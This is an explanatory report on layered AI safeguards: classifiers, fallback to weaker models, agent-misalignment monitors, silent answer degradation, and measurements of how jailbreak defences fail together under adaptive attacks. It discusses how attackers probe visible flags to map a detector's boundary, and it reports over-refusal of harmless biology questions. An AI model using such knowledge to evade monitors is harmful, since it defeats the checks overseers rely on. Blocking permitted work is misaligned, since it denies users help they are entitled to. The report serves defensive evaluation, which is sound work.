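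OpenAI kept the pause and the two-tier monitor for GPT-6 Astra, and gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards on a set of biology requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Both figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the monitor, so the test can't show which layer caused the change.

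### Falling back to a weaker model

If the system sends flagged requests to a less capable model, false alarms do less harm to legitimate users, so the developer can flag more requests. An attacker whose request is flagged gets no more than the weaker model would have provided anyway.

When the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block a prompt in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, users can easily choose to retry it on a less capable model. These safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI accepts that some of the people affected are doing nothing wrong.

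Anthropic made the switch automatic when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected organisations with some safeguards removed. At launch, classifiers on Fable 5 flagged requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and users saw a notice about the switch.

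In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its earlier classifiers had refused about 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic. Because one figure is a share of sessions and the other a share of exchanges, they can be compared only roughly. If each session contained 20 exchanges and flags fell on them at random, fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of exchanges were flagged, about five times the earlier rate.

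The biology classifier was the broadest, and Anthropic said it blocked almost all biology questions at first. The company had tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Without training for the task, the model did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic no longer trusted a classifier that covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It released Fable with an overly broad classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

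Users soon complained. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, pointed out that a model sold as state of the art for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model. (Prions are misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE.) Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

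Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail. It consulted internal and outside experts, then retrained the classifier on new data. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now expect Fable to interpret their lab results, discuss symptoms and help with biology lessons, and clinicians also get more help.

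Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but does not report its recall. If recall on that content held up, most fallbacks at launch were triggered by questions Anthropic had no lasting reason to block. Professional biologists gained much less, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Anthropic also advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

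Fallback depends heavily on the choice of second model, which must be useful enough for honest users but lack the ability that the developer is trying to withhold. A model can meet both conditions in one field and fail in another. Under the rules for the current models, including Fable 5.2, biology questions go to Opus 5, while requests for offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. The second model has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request. Attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

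Fallback can confuse users because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the classifier may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. For developers using Fable through Anthropic's API, a flagged request stops unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

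Anthropic has been slower to relax the cybersecurity classifiers. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports choosing a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Asking a person

A system can also stop and ask a person what to do. The right person to ask depends on the threat. When an agent has misunderstood its task or followed an injected instruction, the user is a good judge because they know what they wanted. If the user is the attacker, someone else has to decide, usually the developer's staff.

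OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour to Astra. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission or deleting things nobody asked it to delete. If the monitor finds something that looks serious, it can pause the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to continue. The monitor keeps running if the user continues.

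A false alarm here delays the user by a few minutes if they are at the keyboard, but they could lose a whole night's work if they left the agent running overnight. The disruption is worse for tasks that run through OpenAI's programming interface, because a stopped conversation there cannot resume. The monitor runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait for the monitor's result, so a harmful action can take effect before the pause. Some programming requests arrive with nothing to link them into one conversation. The monitor can raise an alert about these but cannot pause the task.

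Staff review is too slow and expensive for most flags. At the rates in the opening example, reviewers would read about 54 conversations for each harmful one they found. Developers therefore tend to reserve staff review for accounts that already have several flags.

### Restricting accounts and verifying professionals

Flags are much more informative when the system counts them for each user over time. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest user who sends 1,000 messages will get half a false flag on average. If flags fall at random, only about 1 such user in 6,000 will get five or more. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests to a detector with 95% recall will get about 19. A threshold of five flags would separate these two users almost perfectly.

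The weak point is the assumption that flags occur at random. A virologist's everyday questions might trigger the detector 5% of the time, or about 50 times in 1,000 messages, which would give her more flags than the attacker. Heavy penalties would then fall on the people who most need the model for work in that field.

When an account collects too many flags, OpenAI can suspend or ban it, or take the milder step of withdrawing its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted professionals help that the safeguards block for everyone else.

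Trusted access uses verification to give the system information about the user that a detector can't get from the request. An engineer who has to fix a software flaw and a thief may send the same request, word for word, to show that the flaw is exploitable. With verification, the developer can keep strict detectors for the public without shutting out people who defend against attacks.

OpenAI announced two levels of trusted access for cybersecurity in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red extends to more advanced and offensive tasks. The Next Web reports that the conditions include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and a legal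 attestation.

According to the Astra card, Astra with the standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised tests that imitate an attack, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some safeguards still apply under the programme, since Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests.

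These figures also show that, under the ordinary safeguards, a defender without verification gets almost no help with proof-of-concept exploits, even though the model is very good at them. OpenAI restricts access in countries it considers high-risk, and an independent researcher there may have no way to qualify.

Verified accounts are valuable to thieves, so the programme needs its own protections. For its earlier GPT-5.5 programme, OpenAI required individual members to use phishing-resistant account security, and its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Astra's threat model includes stolen trusted accounts and members who go beyond their approved work. Detectors therefore have to keep running after an account is verified, though the response to a flag should be different.

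### Changing the model's behaviour, openly or silently

The system can change how the model answers instead of stopping or replacing it. It can add a warning to the model's instructions, steer its activations, or switch on a stricter refusal boundary, as OpenAI does with Astra for higher-risk accounts. Honest users still get the strong model, though its answers may be more guarded. These changes also give attackers less help, possibly without revealing that a detector has fired. A warning or a stricter boundary works only if the model follows it, so a jailbreak that has already overcome the model's training may overcome these too.

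Such changes can be invisible to the user, and Anthropic's use of one caused the sharpest dispute over Fable 5. The company worried that the model would speed up AI development, so it added a safeguard that applied to people building frontier language models. This safeguard used no fallback and gave users no notice. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the original system card, it made the model less capable by altering prompts, steering the model or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

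*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, described the visible filters as frustrating but acceptable, because Anthropic had the right to impose them and said when it did. It called the silent safeguard the damaging part of the story.

Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes its explanation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives. A visible one would be easier to work around, it warned, so keeping it robust would mean flagging more harmless requests. Anthropic later revised the system card to record that this safeguard, too, now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

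The company's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Hiding flags from attackers makes the detector's boundary harder to find. An attacker who can see each flag can keep adjusting a request until the flags stop, which reveals the boundary. The developer then has to widen the boundary to leave a margin, so the detector also flags some harmless requests.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 offers some support for this. The company showed outside testers its classifiers' decisions in real time, and found that this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. The testers could also read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, so the result doesn't show how much it helps just to know that a flag has occurred.

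The claim that silent safeguards have few false positives is harder to check, because the people affected don't know they have anything to report. Users complained about visible fallbacks within days, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its classifiers. A silent mistake can also do more damage than a refusal. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best effort, abandon a good idea or publish a misleading comparison between models. A well-funded attacker can compare the answers with another model's and may work out that they have been weakened, so the secrecy could mislead honest users for longer than it misleads such attackers.

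A developer can disclose some details of a flag and withhold others. An honest user needs to know that a safeguard has acted, what kind of content triggered it and what to do next, such as rewording the request, appealing or applying for verification. They don't need the score, the threshold or the stage at which the flag occurred, which are the details that would most help someone evade the safeguard. Fable's current notice is close to this. It tells the user that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

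The case for secrecy is stronger when the system's response to a detector leaves the user's answer unchanged. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests and for false positives. If it reviews an account during that time without telling the user, the user still receives the answer they asked for, and an attacker does not learn which message drew attention.

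## What an extra layer adds, in theory and in measured stacks

Each extra layer uses more computing, adds delay or refuses some harmless requests. Whether it is worth adding depends on how much of the harm missed by the other layers it would stop, and developers rarely publish that figure. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

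### How misses combine

Suppose two detectors check every request, and a harmful one gets through only if both miss it. If the first detector misses a share *p*₁ of harmful requests and the second misses a share *p*₂, the share that both miss is

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the share of requests both detectors would miss if their failures were independent. The second adjusts for the failure correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when two equally good detectors miss exactly the same requests.

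If each detector misses 10% and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.5, the joint miss rate rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 points, to 5.5%. The second detector then catches 45% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if their failures were independent.

Two detectors together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone, provided that neither changes how the other works. When one is much better than the other, this limit also keeps the correlation between their misses (ρ) low. For example, if one detector misses 2% and the other misses 50%, ρ is only 0.14 even when the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing. A low correlation therefore does not prove that a layer is useful.

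A more intuitive measure comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, who devised it for detectors that check agents' actions. It expresses a stack's joint miss rate as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the same result:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Two independent layers count as 2. For two layers that each miss 10%, the measure falls as the correlation rises:

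| Failure correlation | Both layers miss | First layer's misses that the second catches | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

When layers are unequal, the lowest possible value is higher than 1. The detectors that miss 2% and 50% have a geometric mean miss rate of 10%, so they score ln 0.02 / ln 0.1 = 1.70 even when the weaker one adds nothing. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside every result.

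### How false alarms combine

A harmful request has to get past every layer, but any one layer can block a harmless request. If two layers have false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, together they block

*F* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁₂

where *f*₁₂ is the share that both flag. When the rates are low and the errors independent, that overlap is tiny and the rates simply add up. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and block 1% of harmless ones will together miss 0.1% and block about 3%.

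Correlation between layers has opposite effects on missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. If two layers flag the same harmless requests, adding the second blocks few additional ones. A layer that works very differently from the others may catch more of the harmful requests they miss, but it may also block harmless requests they would have let through.

The number of harmless exchanges a second detector blocks for each extra harmful one it stops depends on its false positive rate and on how much its misses overlap with the first detector's. Suppose 100 of ten million exchanges are harmful, and the first detector misses 10 of them. A second detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% wrongly blocks about 5,000 more exchanges, if its false alarms rarely coincide with the first detector's. If it also misses 10% of harmful exchanges, and its misses are independent of the first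 detector's, it stops 9 of the remaining 10 and blocks about 560 harmless exchanges for each. If the failure correlation is 0.5, it stops 4.5 on average, and the number blocked for each doubles to about 1,100.

### Earlier tests of independence

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the answer that most versions give. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently.

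In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

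Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers had made the same mistake without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence can make a system look more reliable than it is, but not that extra versions were useless. They tested only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

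Layers can fail together even when they have no defect in common. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out in mathematical form, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Suppose each of two detectors has a 2% chance of missing any of 90 easy attacks and an 82% chance of missing any of 10 hard ones. Each misses 10% overall. Even if chance alone decides each detector's result on a given attack, independently of the other's, the share they both miss is

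0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068

That is 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. They wrote the joint miss rate of detectors A and B as

*P* = *Q*ₐ*Q*ᵦ + cov(θₐ, θᵦ)

where *Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ are the average miss rates, and θₐ and θᵦ are each detector's chance of missing a particular attack. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. This is the earlier formula in another form, with the correlation traced to differences between attacks.

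The covariance can also be negative. Suppose two types of attack are equally common. Detector A misses 5% of the first type and 40% of the second, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses 22.5% overall, so multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 5.1%. If their failures are independent within each type, the true rate is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise measuring detectors separately on each type of attack and choosing those whose weaknesses differ. Developing two layers separately, as OpenAI does in training Astra's refusals and classifiers, can at best be expected to make their failures close to independent. Choosing a layer to catch the attacks that the others miss can do better than independence.

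Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's wider review of software, *Modeling software design diversity* (2001), found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability. It also found that the versions do not fail independently, which makes it hard to say how reliable a particular system is.

### Seven layers around a small model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured these effects in a stack of defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose this model because they could only study how layers fail together if the layers failed often enough. They tested the stack on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and 100 harmless requests written to resemble them.

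An automated attack targeted each layer in turn. It had information about which defence it faced and adapted its prompts to get past that defence. Each attack ran three times with different random choices, for a total of 300 attempts per layer.

| Layer | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
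| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes refusal likelier | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
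| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and none of the other five significantly changed the attack's success, in the statistical sense, compared with the undefended model.

To see how the layers fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

- **Same behaviours.** The attacker writes a different prompt for each layer, and the measurement shows whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
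- **Same prompts.** Both layers receive an identical prompt, as the formula for two layers assumes.
- **Assembled stack.** The attacker faces all the layers at once, as in a deployed system.

Two layers can fail on the same behaviour without failing on the same prompt, so results measured per behaviour cannot replace results measured per prompt. For example, an attacker might get a request for dangerous instructions past a likelihood filter with one prompt and past a guard model with a different prompt. Used together, the two layers might still stop both prompts.

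### The same behaviours

Among the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard model, correlations for the same behaviours ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, these figures would suggest that the layers share serious weaknesses.

As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model repeatedly and measured how far the runs agreed on which requests succeeded. The average correlation was 0.620, even with no layer present. Five of the 15 pairs of layers scored higher, but by at most 0.026, which is within the range of the three estimates behind the control (0.564 to 0.658). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the failures of any two layers are more correlated than the results of repeated runs of the same attack.

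Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever layer was defending the model, as Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would predict. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, from 0.014 to 0.110, but this does not show that the guard complements those layers, because very different miss rates limit how high a correlation can be. For instance, the guard missed 3% and the likelihood filter missed 72%, so their correlation of 0.110 was about as high as it could be.

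### The same prompts

To compare layers on identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all the attacks and tried each one on every layer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything and both passed on the undefended model's answers, so the figure doesn't show that their weaknesses overlap completely. Two other layers changed almost nothing, while the guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

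A high block rate can also be misleading. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of similar size and age with stronger safety training, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. Recall on harmful requests that the model would answer is a better measure of what a detector adds.

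Comparing each layer with the undefended model on the same prompts shows whether the layer stops attacks that would have succeeded, blocks only attacks that would have failed, or does nothing.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the layers together and compared the result with a prediction based on the separate attacks. In this prediction, a request counted as getting through the stack only if it had got past every layer when each was attacked separately.

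| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six layers without the guard model let through 57% of attacks, about 7 points less than the best single layer. The separate measurements predicted a 17-point improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

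Multiplying the six layers' success rates would have given a far more optimistic answer, about 14%. By Yang's measure, the six were equivalent to about 1.7 independent layers, and the score would have been 1.3 if the other five had added nothing to the best one. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the other six layers helped.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured results to layers that interact once assembled. Luck in the attacks could also explain much of it. A request counts towards the prediction only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and each attack fails on some requests by chance. The formula for two layers shows how much this could matter. Two runs against the undefended model that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

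0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Combining the results of two runs against no defence would therefore predict a success rate of 67%, the same as for the two probes, but the real rate is 74%. Whatever the cause, a developer who combines separate test results in this way will overestimate how well the stack works.

### How over-refusal accumulates

The harmless requests give better evidence that layers interact, because no attack was involved and luck had little part in the result. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of the seven layers alone, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself.

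Two of the layers probably account for this, because they change how the model answers. The refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction, and the aggregator runs altered copies of the request. A request that gets past either layer alone may not get past both. The added instruction also changes the activations that the probes read.

The layers' refusals overlapped when measured separately, which lowered the predicted combined refusal rate to 60%, from the 81% expected if they were independent. But interactions between the layers pushed the full stack's actual rate above 81%. On another set of 400 harmless requests chosen to test over-refusal, the separate results predicted a 90% refusal rate, and the full stack refused 398 (99.5%).

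Ordinary users would see much lower rates, since both sets consist of requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. The figures also show how poorly thresholds transfer. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the first set.

### A different attack and a different model

The guard model looked indispensable against Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, which had a 3% success rate against it. Their second attack, in which another language model read each reply and rewrote its prompt, had a 19% success rate against the guard model. It made about one-thirtieth as many attempts as the first attack and did worse against every other layer.

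The second attack succeeded only 22% of the time against the undefended model, so the guard gave almost no measurable protection against it, although it cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The effectiveness of other layers varied just as widely between attacks. At the same threshold, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one simpler attack and none from the main one. The middle-layer probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the prompts adapted to evade it.

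On Llama-2, the full stack let through none of 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request in both test sets. The undefended model already refused half of the first set. Without the guard model, the six layers together let through 6.3% of attacks, although they were predicted to let through only 1.3%. The best layer alone let through 5.3%.

The study used two small models from 2023, and current models are far more capable and receive different safety training. Most of the results come from one type of attack, tested on 100 requests, each sent as a single message. The results do not show how large the failure correlation is in the stacks that Anthropic or OpenAI run today.

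Correlations are also harder to estimate for strong stacks, because few attacks succeed. Attacks on the undefended Llama-2 succeeded so rarely that the control correlation varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs. Anthropic's testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its latest system, far too few to estimate a correlation. Developers can get more information from the detectors' scores, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they compared how a probe and a text classifier ranked the same attacks.

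### Checking the answer as well as the request

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026), Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji tested training-free defences on two slightly newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the false refusals the defences caused.

Two of the defences acted only on the request. A self-reminder added a note about the model's safety obligations, and spotlighting marked the user's message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence used both methods, then had the same model reread its answer outside the conversation. If the model judged the answer harmful, the system replaced it with a refusal.

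Bayoumi and colleagues first tried one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. They then gave another language model up to ten attempts at each request, letting it adapt its prompts as it went. To measure false refusals, they used 250 safe prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. The last column below is the increase in false refusals divided by the reduction in successful adaptive attacks, both in percentage points.

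| Model and defence | Success with one fixed prompt | Success within ten attempts | Safe prompts refused | Added refusals per point of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 0.09 |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 0.34 |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% | |
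| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% | 0.47 |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% | 0.34 |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% | 0.49 |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but testing with fixed prompts made it look much stronger than it was. On Qwen, its failure rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0% when the attacker could try again. On Llama, the two simpler defences had similar failure rates with fixed prompts (8.0% and 7.0%), but with ten attempts, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

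Most of the increase on Qwen came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding a detector's decisions may therefore give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. However, OpenAI found that outside testers worked more systematically when they could see its classifiers' decisions.

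On Qwen, stronger defences added more false refusals per point of protection. The rate was highest in the move from spotlighting to the layered defence, which added 7.2 points of false refusals for 11.7 points of protection, or about 0.62 per point. The self-reminder's low rate is uncertain because it refused only three more safe prompts than the undefended model. On Llama, the rate did not rise steadily, and the layered defence's advantage over the self-reminder was not statistically significant.

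### Which kind of layer helped

Adding a check on the answer stopped more attacks than adding a second defence on the request. In the test with fixed prompts on Qwen, spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks. Adding the self-reminder reduced that to 18.3%, and adding the check on the answer reduced it to 9.7%.

Spotlighting and the self-reminder, the two defences on the request, both work by adding an instruction. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that this gives them a shared weakness, because an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until the model ignores the added instruction. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting also got past the self-reminder, compared with about 60% if the failures had been unrelated, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Some of this overlap probably comes from requests that easily get past any defence, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's control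 with the undefended model showed.

The check on the answer also caused fewer of the false refusals: 16 of the 49 safe prompts that the layered defence refused on Qwen, and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A developer might therefore get a better trade-off between safety and false refusals by checking only answers, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that arrangement against the adaptive attacker.

An earlier version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence shows how one layer can limit another. It used a classifier to select which requests to protect, so that harmless ones could avoid the extra refusals. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe and passed them on unprotected, and these accounted for 73% of successful attacks. They removed the classifier and protected every request.

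The check on the answer is limited by its reliance on the judgement of the model it protects. The tests also used small models, and a single classifier decided which attacks had succeeded. The attack success rates are lower bounds because a real attacker can make more than ten attempts.

### What a sound test of a stack must include

A tester has to attack the complete stack as users will meet it, with the same model, thresholds and order of layers. The attacker should know what defences are present, adapt to them and have many attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that, in earlier research, attacks aimed at whole pipelines beat defences that had withstood ordinary attacks. The tester needs at least two different kinds of attack, because the guard model's result changed so completely with the second. The tester should also report results for each type of attack separately, so that a strong average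 does not hide a weakness to one of them.

The tester also needs comparison runs. Attacking the undefended model several times shows how often the attack works and how much its results vary by chance. Removing each layer in turn and repeating the attack shows what that layer adds. A layer's accuracy alone doesn't show this. Yang found that, for agent actions, improving one layer didn't help the stack as a whole catch anything new.

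Testing the full stack also requires running harmless requests through it and counting every refusal, whether from a detector or the model. A sample of ordinary traffic shows what most users will experience, and harder requests from fields such as medicine and security show which users will be wrongly refused most often. A stack that stops more attacks after a change may be refusing more of everything, so the attacks and the harmless requests need to be run on the same version with the same settings.

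Small test sets limit the conclusions these measurements can support. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, a set of 100 should produce about one joint miss when the layers' misses are independent and five or six when their correlation is 0.5. Chance could easily hide that difference. Even when no attack succeeds in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The 300 attempts on Llama-2 covered only 100 different requests, so they provide weaker evidence than 300 independent attempts would.

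Testers should decide before they start whether a case sent to a human reviewer counts as stopped. Yang found that changing this rule reversed five conclusions. It makes sense to count such cases as stopped only if a reviewer will act before the harm occurs. Testers should also record which model answered each request. In Yang's study, for 50 of one detector's 112 batches, a provider supplied a different model version from the one requested, and usually the only sign was a field in the log.

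## Whether detectors catch what refusal training misses

A detector in front of a model prevents harm only when it flags a request the model would have answered. Suppose the model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A detector that flags only the 100 answered requests would prevent all the harm with a recall of 10%, while one that flags only the 900 refused requests would prevent none of it despite a recall of 90%.

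Recall on answered requests is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags among those the model would answer. If the model answers a share *a* of the harmful requests in a test, the ordinary recall is

*R* = *aR*ₐₙₛ + (1 − *a*)*R*ᵣₑf

where *R*ₐₙₛ is recall on answered requests and *R*ᵣₑf is recall on refused ones. The share of requests that end in a harmful answer is *a*(1 − *R*ₐₙₛ), which doesn't depend on *R*ᵣₑf at all. For a well-trained model *a* is small, so ordinary recall mostly measures how well the detector repeats the model's own refusals.

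To measure *R*ₐₙₛ, a tester has to run the model without the detector, because a blocked request never reaches the model. In one test in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the guard model WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 3 of them. How much a guard helps also depends on the model it protects. When the requests arrived as images, an image-reading guard cut harmful answers from 6% to 0% for one model and from 60% to 2% for another that refused much less.

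Flags on refused requests can still contribute to an account review, but they don't belong in a count of harmful answers prevented.

### The same request in three wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured seven detectors' recall on answered requests. The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three wordings. The indirect version implies the aim, for example through a hypothetical question or a story. The direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version names the harm outright. A language model wrote the versions the benchmarks lacked, and two models checked that all three asked for the same thing.

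Karne sent every version eight times to Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found an answer that was still harmful as a response to the original request.

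Four of the seven detectors were guard models that read only the request. Two were activation probes on Gemma. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's activations with its average activations for harmful and for harmless requests. Karne set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the results for indirect wording. Its last column shows how many requests each detector missed out of the 344 that were answered because of softer wording.

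| Detector | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

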